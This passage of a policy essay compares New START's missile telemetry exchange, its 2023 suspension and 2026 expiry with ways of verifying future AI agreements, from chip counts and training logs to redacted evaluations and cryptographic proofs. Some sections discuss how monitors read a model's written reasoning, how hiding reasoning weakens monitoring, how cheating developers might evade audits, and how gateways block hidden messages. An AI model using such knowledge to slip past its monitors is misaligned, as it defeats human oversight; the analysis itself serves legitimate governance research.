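Article X of New START bans concealment that impedes verification, in language close to START's. This wording could have revived the old argument, but the annex expressly allows any method of denying access to telemetry from launches outside the exchange. Gates had also said that the United States did not need the telemetry, so an American official would have found it hard to claim that Russian encryption impeded verification.

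### What a recording contained

The annex did not specify the amount of data. The Bilateral Consultative Commission settled this on 7 February 2012 in its second agreement, published together with its *Agreement Number 1* (2012). A recording would run from first-stage ignition to the command that separated the bus from the final stage. If the missile carried another payload and no bus, the recording would end with the command that released the first object.

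New START recordings therefore left out the bus's own flight. START's acceleration profiles had followed the bus through all its releases, but a New START recording stopped before the first one. The recipient could not count the releases, see how far apart the bus could aim its warheads or tell when it might be dropping decoys. This is some of the information that designers of missile defences most want, which probably explains why Russia wanted to protect it.

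The recipient also got far less explanation of the data. START had required the testing side to explain seven of the 128 words in the invented telemetry frame. The commission's 2012 agreement required a name, location and description only for the separation command, which is part of a single word. The testing side could give everything else, including acceleration, an arbitrary label.

An experienced analyst could still learn a good deal, because the acceleration channel is easy to recognise without a label and useful without units. The recording covers the final stage's whole burn, the part of the flight analysts use to estimate how much a missile can lift.

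Under the compromise, a New START recording gave the recipient a good basis for estimating throw-weight, which the treaty did not limit. The recording left out the release of reentry vehicles, even though warheads were the main thing the treaty limited. The arrangement made sense only because inspectors counted warheads by looking at deployed missiles.

In a failed test, if the missile stopped responding to its controls before the bus separated, the recording could end one second later, or when the signal was lost if that happened first. The recipient might see the fault begin but not how it developed. In any case, a government that wanted to hide a failure could provide the recording of a different flight.

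The recordings also arrived long after the flights. The treaty first required the two sides to discuss the exchange within the first 65 days of the year, and in October 2015 the commission extended this to 120 days. The two sides agreed on 19 April 2016 how many flights from 2015 to cover, so the recordings were due by 18 June. If one side had chosen a flight from early January 2015, the other might have waited more than 17 months for its recording, compared with a limit of 65 days under START.

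A recipient that found the interpretive data inadequate had 180 days to complain, and the testing side had 60 days to respond. In the slowest case, an analyst might have waited more than two years after a flight for a usable explanation of the telemetry format. That delay is tolerable for building confidence, but it would be a serious defect in a system meant to detect violations in time to act on them.

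### One launch a year

The two sides demonstrated their equipment to each other during the treaty's first year. In September 2012 the commission listed the equipment each side could buy from the other. Russia offered a playback device made in St Petersburg, with its software and manuals in Russian. The United States offered a device from a company in Silver Spring, Maryland, with a keyboard, a mouse and two cables.

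In February 2012, in its first decision on numbers, the commission agreed that each side would hand over telemetry on one launch from 2011. State Department slides from the treaty's early years confirm that the exchange took place. The US Defense Department's collection of signed decisions shows the same number every year through the decision of April 2019, which covered launches in 2018. Over those eight years each side agreed to hand over eight recordings, out of the 40 the treaty would have allowed.

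Critics objected immediately. The Daily Signal, a conservative outlet founded by the Heritage Foundation, complained that American negotiators had given in to Russian demands again. It said they had already let telemetry decline from a means of verification to a mere "transparency measure", and that exchanging data on only one launch would undermine even that. It also feared, correctly, that the decision would set a precedent.

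Gates's statement answers the first part of the complaint, because a treaty without a throw-weight limit did not need START's telemetry rules. The Congressional Research Service describes New START's exchange as a way to increase transparency and give each side some understanding of the other's forces. Critics could reasonably reply that Obama and Medvedev should have chosen to limit throw-weight, but more telemetry would not have met that objection.

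Whether one recording was enough for transparency depends on which flight it came from. The first readable flight of a new missile is much more informative than the tenth, because the missile's basic weights and engines stay largely the same between tests. Analysts could use that first flight to calibrate their radar and infrared data, then apply the results to encrypted flights of the same missile. Eight recordings would therefore have been valuable if each covered a different missile.

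But the critics were right that the rules allowed the exchange to be nearly worthless, because the treaty did not require either side to share data from different types of missile. Russia could have sent a recording of an old, familiar missile every year and encrypted every test of its new ones. The United States could also have picked its least interesting flight, although it had less to hide. The commission's decisions do not name the missiles, and New START prohibits each side from publishing the other's data without agreement in the commission, so outsiders cannot tell how useful the exchange was.

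### The suspension of 2023

The treaty's other verification measures were already failing when the telemetry exchange stopped. In August 2022 Russia refused an American inspection, and that year it also stopped attending the Bilateral Consultative Commission. On 21 February 2023 President Vladimir Putin announced that Russia would suspend its participation in New START without withdrawing, as Reuters reported. A week later Russia formally notified the United States of the suspension and stopped sending the data and notifications the treaty required. It said it would still observe the limits on weapons.

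The State Department told Russia in March that the suspension was legally invalid, so Russia was still bound by all its obligations. The department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) explains the four measures that the United States then announced in response. The United States withheld twice-yearly data on its forces from the end of March. From 1 June it also withheld most notifications, blocked Russian inspections and stopped providing telemetry from its missile launches.

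Calling the halt to telemetry a countermeasure was somewhat misleading. In international law, a countermeasure is normally a step that would be unlawful if the other side had not first broken its obligations. But the State Department argued in the same document that the treaty did not require the United States to hand over any telemetry until both sides had agreed on how many launches to cover. Since Russia would not meet to agree on a number, the United States had no obligation to suspend.

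The treaty's weak point was that it set no minimum for the number of launches covered by the telemetry exchange. In its 2025 report, the State Department found that Russia had broken the treaty by refusing to discuss and agree on that number from 2023. The violation was fairly easy to identify because Russia would not attend the treaty's commission at all. If Russian officials had attended and rejected every number the Americans proposed, it would have been much harder to say exactly what they had violated.

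The Arms Control Association's *Russia to Consider U.S. Arms Control Proposal* described the American measures as reversible. It also quoted a State Department official as saying that Moscow had "refused to change their current course" in talks shortly before the June announcement. Neither side resumed the exchange.

The loss of telemetry seems to have done little harm to verification. The 2025 report says the United States could not determine whether Russia had stayed within the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads throughout 2024. The United States had high confidence that Russia had not greatly exceeded the limit, but thought Russia might have slightly exceeded it for part of the year. To explain the uncertainty, the report cites the missing inspections, data updates and notifications but not the missing telemetry, which is good evidence that Gates was right in 2010.

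Under a separate 1988 agreement, the two countries still notify each other before launching long-range ballistic missiles, and the United States said in June 2023 that it would continue to do so. Listeners therefore know when to expect a flight, but notification does not make the signal readable.

### After the treaty

Russia and the United States extended New START for five years in February 2021, the longest extension the treaty allowed, so keeping its limits after 5 February 2026 would have required a new arrangement. Russia offered to keep observing the limits, but the United States was not interested and said it wanted a better agreement that included China, according to Kommersant. Russia's offer concerned the limits on weapons, so it would probably not have revived the telemetry exchange.

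Two days after the treaty expired, Lewis and Stein (2026) discussed a reported handshake deal in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, an episode of their arms control podcast. Under the deal, the two governments would reportedly do nothing drastic for six months while they talked about a future agreement. If such a deal existed, it produced little. When the six months ended in August, Kommersant's source said that the two countries were not in dialogue and that Russia saw no point in making further proposals.

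Each government blamed the other. Gennady Gatilov, Russia's envoy to the UN in Geneva, told the Russian state outlet Sputnik that Washington had declared itself ready to use its "breakaway nuclear capability" (*New START Not Extended Due to US Push to Maintain Nuclear Capability*, 2026). He probably meant the stored warheads that the United States could put back on its missiles. If so, Russia was worried about spare capacity, the same concern that had led the Americans to care about throw-weight.

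In late September the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that talks on a replacement should already have begun, because the subject was complex and experts would need a long time. His estimate was reasonable, given how long START had taken to negotiate.

On 19 November 2026 Putin, President Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen, China. They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". But their joint statement included no steps towards limiting nuclear arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) adds that the leaders announced no arms control talks and no timetable for the dialogue. Putin said the statement set no ambitious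 goals.

As of December 2026, no treaty between the United States and Russia restricts the encryption of missile telemetry. New START's bans on jamming and on interfering with the other side's satellites have also lapsed. The treaty's end in February changed little for telemetry, because each side could already encrypt the telemetry from all but a few of its tests, and neither had handed over a recording since the suspension.

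China was not a party to SALT, START or New START. An agreement that included it would probably revive the Russian complaint of 2009, because if the three countries shared data on equal numbers of launches, the one testing the most new missiles would give away the most. They would also have to decide whether they needed telemetry at all. If a new treaty only counted warheads and launchers, as New START did, inspections would matter much more than telemetry. A limit on what each missile could carry would make flight-test data important again.

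Each side still has the data it collected earlier. The Congressional Research Service noted in 2011 that the START data would remain useful for as long as the missiles of that period stayed in service, so the data become less useful as Russia retires its Soviet-era missiles. START's full exchange did not cover missiles that first flew after December 2009. For those missiles, American analysts have only what they could intercept and any recordings Russia chose to send.

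## 2023 to 2026: what AI records would reveal beyond compliance

Governments and AI companies have begun to discuss AI rules that would require verification, and the records that could prove compliance raise much the same problem as telemetry. A developer's logs can show whether it stayed under a limit, but most of them would also help a rival build a better model.

A developer trains an AI model on thousands of specialised chips in a data centre. The chips process an enormous quantity of text and other data, and adjust the billions of numbers, called weights, that make up the model. The total number of arithmetic operations this takes is the training compute, which regulators have used as a rough guide to how capable a model is likely to be. According to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025), the EU's AI Act imposed extra requirements on general-purpose models trained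 with more than 10²⁵ operations, and an American framework set a threshold of 10²⁶.

Several authors have looked to arms control for ways to check such rules. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, lists START's ban on concealing flight-test data among the ways to make it harder for a government to report invented results. Baker expects chip owners to worry that inspections would expose their data and software to spies. Nuclear powers have let inspectors come close to missiles and warheads, so this worry could be manageable if engineers find ways to check chips without exposing what runs on them.

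*The GPT Dilemma* (2024) and *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) both draw on the inspections under the INF Treaty. The 2026 paper describes a neutron detector that could distinguish the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, and concludes that AI has no comparable way to detect danger in advance. The closer parallels below, between telemetry and particular AI records, do not come from these works.

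Unlike a missile's telemetry, a training run's measurements travel along cables inside a building, where no foreign antenna can pick them up. An outsider needs the developer's cooperation, a spy or a leak to get them, and usually has no independent copy to compare with what the developer hands over.

### What each record shows

| Record | A rule it could help to check | What else it discloses |
|---|---|---|
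| Chip counts and running time | A cap on training compute | The developer's budget and its supply of chips |
| Power use | A ban on undeclared training runs | When runs start, stop and fail |
| Training logs | A cap on compute spent making models more capable | Methods, data and research plans |
| Evaluation results | A ban on models above a certain level of skill, for example at cyberattacks | Abilities and weaknesses of unreleased models |
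| Logs of a deployed model's work | A ban on certain uses | Customers' business and private conversations |

Counting chips is the closest thing in AI to counting missile silos. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests cameras in data centres, and checks of each building's design to prevent hidden rooms full of chips. Nuclear inspectors already make such checks. These measures would keep most details of how a company trains its models private, but they wouldn't show what the chips are doing. The paper adds that a major AI company claiming to spend $1 billion of compute on weather simulations might arouse suspicion. To check such a claim, an inspector would have to look at the work itself, and records of that work are much more sensitive than a chip count.

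Power use gives a rough check from outside. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) proposes looking for data centres that consume more energy than their reported activity would explain. A monthly electricity bill would reveal little else, but second-by-second readings could show when a training run crashed and how long the engineers took to restart it, much as a missile's acceleration trace shows when each stage shuts down.

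Training logs reveal far more. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) designed a log for checking how much of its compute a company uses to make its models more capable. For each research job, the company would record who ran it, when, on what type of chip, with what code and datasets, and which other jobs it started. The public would get only a short summary, perhaps every two weeks. In their example, 64 percent of the company's compute goes to capabilities research, 19 percent to serving customers and 4 percent to other research, and 7 percent is idle. The company would also describe about 30 randomly chosen projects that it had classified as not contributing to capabilities.

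An outside auditor would verify the summary, and would need access to nearly all of the company's research programme to do so thoroughly. Dean and Larsen think the basic version of their method would fail against serious attempts to cheat, but they believe additional measures could keep the error to about 6 percent.

The auditor needs so much information because the rule depends on what each job was for. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) point out that counting everything an AI company does as capabilities work would be simplest, since the auditor could then look at total compute and ignore the code. They propose a narrower definition because a company held to such a limit would have to cut its safety research and its service to customers too. SALT II's exception for lighter missiles caused a similar problem, because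 analysts had to find out why a missile's throw-weight had fallen.

One line in a training log can be informative without disclosing any method. Loss measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training, and lower is better. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's loss trend. He proposed that companies set common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and cross each one only once they could better understand and monitor their models.

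Anthropic's chief science officer replied with Anthropic's own curve. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that companies rarely share such data and that loss can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. The curve shows rivals how fast a company is improving, but not how. If they also learned how much compute each model had used, they could work out how efficient the company's methods were. Loss also doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code, so a company could keep to a loss limit and still make its models much more capable.

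Evaluation results bear more directly on danger. Baker gives the example of a rule that developers stop training a large model if its offensive cyber abilities reach a set level on an objective benchmark. A pass or fail would be enough to check compliance, but the full results would also show a rival which attacks the model can carry out and where it gets stuck. *The GPT Dilemma* predicts that governments will be cautious about sharing evaluations that touch on security, and that exchanges between the United States and China would have to start in less sensitive areas. That is realistic, but a rule would matter most in the sensitive areas.

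The secrets in a deployed model's logs mostly belong to people outside the company that runs it. Under Dean and Larsen's scheme, the company would record which account made each request, which model answered and how much text it processed. It would also keep the conversation unless the customer had arranged otherwise. Missile telemetry disclosed the testing government's own secrets, and that government could decide whether a treaty was worth the loss. An AI company can't so easily make that decision for a hospital or a law firm. If it exempts them, the auditor knows how much text the model processed for them but not what the work was.

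### An invented training run

Suppose a rule limits training to 10²⁶ operations, and a developer trains a model on 20,000 chips for 90 days. Each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second in theory. In practice chips spend some of their time waiting for data or for one another, and the run achieves 40 percent of the theoretical speed, a figure engineers call utilisation. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the total is:

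20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 6.2 × 10²⁵

The developer has complied. The answer "under the limit" reveals none of the four inputs, but an inspector needs some of them to verify it. An inspector who knew only the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run would have to allow for full utilisation, which gives 1.56 × 10²⁶ operations and exceeds the limit. To clear the developer, the inspector also has to establish that utilisation was below 64 percent. If the run had lasted 57 days, the inspector would not have needed to know the utilisation, because even at full utilisation the chips would not have reached the limit.

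Utilisation is the input that reveals most about the developer's engineers. A rival that gets only 30 percent out of the same chips would need 120 days for the same run, and would now know that it can be done in 90. Companies seldom publish the figure. In a study of what drives the growth of training compute, the research group Epoch AI had utilisation estimates for only 22 models.

Suppose the inspector publishes only the total compute and keeps all the inputs secret. Rivals may already have estimated that total by testing the finished model's abilities. If they estimated 2 × 10²⁶ operations and the published total is about a third of that, they learn that the developer's methods are about three times as efficient as they thought.

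| What the inspector publishes | What a rival that had guessed 2 × 10²⁶ learns about efficiency |
|---|---|
| The total, 6.2 × 10²⁵ | About 3.2 times better than it thought |
| "Under 10²⁶" | At least twice as good as it thought |
| "Under 10²⁷" | Nothing |

A threefold difference is large, but AI developers could close it fairly quickly. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put many models on a single scale of ability and estimated that AI methods were becoming about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, a factor of 3.2 is worth about eight months of progress. The rival would learn that the improvement was possible but not how the developer had achieved it, though knowing it was possible may be enough to justify spending more on the search.

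Even the bare answer about compliance can therefore reveal more than compliance. How much it reveals depends on what rivals believed beforehand, and they learn most when the limit is close to what they think the best developers are using. A limit far above that level would reveal nothing, but it also wouldn't restrain anyone.

A low compute total could also mislead the rival, because it may reflect efficient methods or leave out a lot of the work. When the EU drafted the AI Act, pretraining made up 90 to 99 percent of total training compute, according to Epoch AI. Developers now also use a lot of compute to generate synthetic training data and to train models further in reasoning, and regulators often don't count these operations. An inspector has the same difficulty judging the total, and must see records of all the other work that might belong in it to know that it is complete.

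### Anthropic's statement on training compute

In a post of 4 December 2026, Kaplan disclosed almost this kind of information. He wrote that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10²⁶ operations, and that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. He attributed most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, but still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

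A rival that had believed the higher estimates could reason as in the example, but it could infer little because Kaplan gave no figure for any particular model. The word "most" also allows exceptions, and someone replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong discussion, pointed out that Anthropic's largest models may well have used more. According to backslashN, the company did clarify that its figures include training after pretraining.

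The statement was more useful to anyone designing rules. If some of the most capable models need fewer than 10²⁶ operations, a rule that starts at 10²⁶ won't cover them. backslashN called this "really bad news" for proposed agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters of chips, since a smaller, unmonitored cluster might soon be enough to train a dangerous model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) had already warned that better algorithms let developers do more with small amounts of compute, and that developers can combine several small data centres for one large training run. The 20,000 chips in the example could reach 10²⁶ operations in about 145 days, and 2,000 of them could reach 10²⁵ in the same time.

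For a regulator checking one company against an existing limit, the efficiency of the company's methods is excess information. But a government choosing the limit needs to know roughly how much compute a dangerous model takes, and has to keep finding out as methods improve. Missile negotiators had an easier task, because a kilogram of throw-weight meant much the same in 1991 as in 1979.

Because Anthropic volunteered the information, it could choose a form that revealed little. It had been much less forthcoming a month earlier, when outsiders asked the questions.

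### What METR saw and what it could publish

METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models. From 12 August to 29 October 2026 it investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to a METR passage quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic supplied metrics on pretraining and reinforcement learning, the training compute used in each area, test scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. METR also interviewed staff.

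Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) begins by warning that Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and used it to remove most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic described the redactions as aimed at "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

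METR had kept the right to tell readers that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it. But METR could not describe some of the redactions clearly without disclosing what they hid. American negotiators had a similar problem in the 1970s, when they had to discuss concealment without mentioning telemetry.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the published evidence, which showed that Anthropic's scores on an index combining many benchmarks had risen at about 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025. Under other assumptions about how hard the tasks were, the figure could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. A reader with only the published numbers therefore could not rule out that progress had hardly sped up. METR had stronger reasons for its conclusion but could not publish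 them. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, which would have helped outsiders judge whether the acceleration was likely to continue.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. This argument is stronger than the usual claim of trade secrecy because the assessment was about the danger of AI research outpacing people's ability to control it, and publishing the methods that speed up research could spread that danger to every other laboratory.

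There are both commercial and safety reasons to hide the same pages, so an outsider can't tell which reason led to any particular redaction. METR itself wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Mowshowitz wanted fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary to get a report at all, and suggested that Congress should ask for the full version.

Some of the private evidence also concerned whether Anthropic had crossed a threshold it had set for itself. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same report, as Brinsa recounts, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading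 indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

The public sentence was accurate, but it sounded much more certain than the private one. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe. METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The uncertainty that Anthropic had left out of the public version therefore bore directly on compliance.

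Earlier reviews had caused less difficulty. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts. After METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, Sato, writing for METR, listed what METR had redacted and said none of it had affected the conclusions. Those reviews mainly concerned what a model might do. The 2026 assessment examined how a company does its research and how quickly, which is what competitors most want to know. Unsurprisingly, far more of the evidence was secret.

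Anthropic has proposed to make some of this reporting routine. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out three things to track: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates its compute. The company also plans to host evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to its own risk assessment teams'. The evaluators could check one another's judgment, which would help with METR's complaint, but readers would still see only what the company agreed to release.

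### Hidden reasoning text

Many current models write out their working before they answer, and this text is often much longer than the answer. It is perhaps the AI record most like telemetry. It helps engineers see what a model is doing and where it goes wrong, and outsiders can use it both to check the model and to copy it.

Developers often give customers a summary of a model's reasoning instead of the raw text. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it withheld the raw reasoning and named competitive advantage as one of its reasons. If the raw reasoning were visible, a rival could put many thousands of difficult questions to the model, collect the reasoning, and train its own model to imitate it. The rival would save much of the cost of discovering how to produce such reasoning. A developer can't limit access to honest customers, because anyone with a credit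 card can sign up.

OpenAI also gave a safety reason. If customers could read all of the model's reasoning, the company would be under pressure to train the model to make that reasoning polite and respectable. The reasoning might then become a worse guide to what the model was about to do.

The case against hiding a model's written reasoning is that it takes evidence away from the people who rely on the model. A customer who gets a wrong answer can't see which step failed and has to trust that the summary is fair. Outside researchers also lose a way of catching bad behaviour. In tests in mid-2025, METR gave models problems that they could solve only by using a planted clue. When a model needed to write out its reasoning to use the clue, an automated monitor could almost always tell from the text that it had done so. The finding covers only tasks hard enough to require written reasoning, and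 models that can do more without writing it down leave less to monitor.

Hiding a model's reasoning also protects its developer less than it might seem to. Rivals can still train on the answers and summaries, and if another developer publishes the full reasoning of a comparable model, they can train on that instead. Hiding the reasoning helps most when it is clearly better than anything rivals can get elsewhere.

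Developers have been more willing to show their models' reasoning to evaluators than to customers. According to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all let METR read the reasoning of internal models while testing them. METR then wrote a private report for each company, and the companies could approve which non-public evidence it published. Evaluators have less reason than competitors to copy a model, so the companies risk less by showing them its reasoning. But competitors can still read whatever reasoning the evaluators publish, and METR's public report on GPT-5 omitted material including some of the longer extracts of the model's reasoning.

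## Which telemetry remedies carry over to AI records

A treaty on AI could copy SALT II's conditional ban on encryption, START's fixed list of data or New START's small quota of flights. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) says START is perhaps the existing agreement most similar to one that would limit advanced AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a full draft treaty to stop the development of AI far more capable than people, twice cites START's telemetry exchange as a precedent.

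All three approaches would work less well for AI, mainly because outsiders often can't tell that a training run has happened. The missile treaties also had no way to report whether a party had complied without releasing the underlying records. Engineers have proposed methods for doing this with AI, but most are still unproven at the scale a treaty would need.

### A ban on concealment

The draft treaty repeats, almost word for word, SALT I's ban on deliberate concealment that impedes verification. An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would judge complaints by consensus, so each country could block a finding against itself, as each superpower could in the 1970s. The draft does at least give a country only 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself.

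"Impede" would be even harder to apply than it was in SALT II. American analysts had recordings of uncoded Soviet tests, so they could notice when a familiar signal disappeared. AI companies routinely encrypt their data to keep out criminals and competitors, and there is no earlier period of openness to return to. The draft also counts cyber operations among national technical means. If a company fixed a security hole that a foreign government's spies were using, that government might therefore accuse the company's government of illegal concealment. The draft protects only monitoring that is consistent with international law, but lawyers could argue at length about whether hacking qualifies.

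A complaint could also reveal how the complaining side gets its information. If American officials objected that a Chinese company had built a roof over its cooling equipment, Chinese engineers would learn that American satellites had been using heat to estimate how hard the data centre was working, and could find a less obvious way to hide the heat.

The ban would still be useful for large physical objects, such as data centres and their power supplies. Baker points out that the first few US-Soviet nuclear treaties relied on national technical means alone, which suggests governments accept this kind of monitoring fairly readily. But a forbidden training run in a known data centre may look much like a permitted one from outside.

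### A list of records to hand over

START's approach would require developers to supply the same records for every run. Under the draft treaty, they could not train a model using more than 10²⁴ operations, and would have to report any run above 10²² operations before starting it. The report would include all the training code and data, and an estimate of total compute. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve the run in writing at the site, and could not take any data away.

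The treaty's technical body would decide whether it had enough access, and could refuse permission for the run if it did not. This is a big improvement on SALT II, under which the United States had to show, after the missile had flown, that Soviet encryption mattered. But either country's inspectors could hold up the other's permitted research for no good reason.

A fixed list reveals little about what the verifier suspects, because the verifier requests the same things every time, but it can go out of date. The parties to START could rely on acceleration and separation times for fifteen years. A list for AI written when pretraining used nearly all the compute might have missed reinforcement learning, which is now very important. Each request to add a new kind of record would then hint at what the verifier had learned.

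START also let the testing side withhold the names of most measurements. An AI company could hand over its training logs without labels, but this would protect very little. Loss typically falls steeply at first and then levels off, so a rival could probably recognise the unlabelled curve as easily as missile analysts recognised chamber pressure. Training code is even harder to disguise, because anyone who reads it can see the method.

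The draft's list would therefore produce a huge amount of excess information. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that such code could become as sensitive as the location of nuclear weapons. The draft has safeguards against copying, but it also requires the technical body to pass everything it receives to the United States and China unfiltered, so anything an American company gave the body could end up with the Chinese government.

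That might be tolerable under a treaty that stops most advanced development, because the secrets would lose much of their commercial value. The invented run in the previous section used 62 times the draft's limit. If companies were still competing, they would need a much shorter list. For a cap on compute, the number and type of chips, the run's dates and an upper bound on utilisation would be enough.

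Any such list covers only the runs that a developer declares. Under START, a missing tape was obvious because the other side's radars had probably detected the missile's flight, but there might be no evidence that a training log is missing.

### A quota of runs

If an AI treaty copied New START, each country might choose one of its training runs each year and open the records of that run. The parties would only have to judge whether those records were complete, not how much disclosure was enough for verification. The verifier would not reveal any suspicions, because it would not request specific records.

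A developer allowed to choose which run to disclose would pick its least interesting one and keep the others closed. Selective disclosure was acceptable under New START because inspectors counted warheads separately. Without a similar check on the undisclosed runs, a disclosure quota for AI runs might build some confidence but would verify almost nothing.

Choosing the runs at random would be much better. Suppose a company does 200 large runs in a year and two of them break a rule. An auditor who draws 20 at random has a 19 percent chance of picking at least one of the two, and an auditor who draws 100 has about a 75 percent chance. A random draw also doesn't reveal the auditor's suspicions. However, the auditor needs a complete list of runs to draw from, and a cheating company would leave those two off it.

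The draft treaty has a different kind of quota, which allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country. A government requesting one needs credible information about dangerous activity at the site. It would have to persuade a council that may include the suspected country, which might expose a spy or a sensor. Mixing in some randomly chosen sites would help hide its sources, but the requirement for credible information seems to rule that out. The council must also approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States and China could each veto inspections on their own territory.

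### Answers without records

*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) explains that cryptographers call a check "zero knowledge" if the verifier learns whether a claim about hidden data is correct and nothing else about the data. The claim itself can still reveal something about the data, as the invented training run showed.

One way to approach this ideal is to build the check into hardware. Some recent AI chips support confidential computing, which lets a chip process data that its operator can't see. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes how two parties could use it. They first inspect a program together. Each then supplies encrypted data that only this program, running on specific hardware, can open. The chip runs the program and signs the result. A developer could supply a model and a government the test questions, without either seeing the other's material.

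The government has good reasons to keep its questions secret. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to pass, and *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) adds that a test of a model's knowledge of biological weapons may itself contain dangerous knowledge. The nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have already demonstrated an exchange that keeps the questions secret. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes OpenMined's work with the institute and an earlier use of OpenMined's software to study how social media platforms recommend posts.

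*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes hardware that could certify that a training run stayed within limits on compute, data and model size without disclosing the actual figures. The hardware could not provide information about data centres where it isn't installed.

The main doubt is whether the hardware is secure. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* reports that a graduate student broke the protection of an Intel security module with a laptop, and that Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's related technologies in 2024. Manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after selling a chip, and replacing four million AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Scale is another problem. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that confidential computing did not yet work across several AI chips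 at once, so it suited a small test better than a large training run.

Cryptographic proofs remove the need to trust a chip maker. The developer first publishes a short fingerprint of its model, which prevents it from swapping in a different one later. It then generates a proof that a specified computation on that model gave a specified result. Anyone can check the proof within seconds.

Generating the proof takes far longer. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) report in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that one system needed about 13 minutes to prove that a model with 13 billion weights had processed 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words) once. Proving one step of a limited form of fine-tuning, which adjusts an existing model, took about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At that ratio, proving the hypothetical 90-day run would take the same chips almost 250 years.

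These systems are getting faster, though. Xia and colleagues also list a newer one that handles 53 tokens a second for a model with 31 billion weights. The older system handles about 2.5, but the two ran on different hardware.

In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the developer proves how well the finished model does on test inputs set by an auditor, instead of proving how it was trained. For a model with 13 billion weights, proving the parts of the computation that the method covered took 131 seconds, regardless of how long the training had lasted. This could help enforce a rule about what a model can do, but not a cap on the compute used to train it. And any proof covers only the work the developer chooses to prove.

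The developer could also send its records to a third-party data centre that both sides trust, which would rerun part of the training and release only its finding. Rerunning 1 percent of the hypothetical training run would take the equivalent of 200 chips for 90 days.

Getting exactly the same results is difficult because chips can add numbers in different orders and round them slightly differently. *OVIG* (2026) therefore tolerates the small differences that appear when honest developers repeat a calculation on different hardware. A wider tolerance would reduce false accusations but leave more room to cheat.

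The third party could use human auditors, who can follow up a surprising result but will remember what they have seen. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that AI auditors might eventually do the same job, since the parties could erase the AI's memory afterwards.

### A gateway that fingerprints traffic

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes using hashes to make a developer's records hard to forge. A hash is a short string that a computer calculates from data. Changing even one bit of the data gives a completely different hash, and nobody can practically work backwards from the hash to the data.

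The process would work like this:

1. The developer cuts off a data centre from the outside world except through a gateway. Monitors check the building for other connections.
2. The gateway scrubs each packet of data on its way through. It overwrites arbitrary numbers in the packet's header, which could carry a hidden message, with random ones. Both sides help to generate the random numbers, so neither can control them. The gateway also releases packets on a fixed schedule, so that their timing can't carry a message.
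3. A processor hashes the contents of the packets and sends the hashes to the verifier along a separate optical fibre. A splitter gives the developer a copy of the light in the fibre, so it can confirm that nothing except hashes is leaving.
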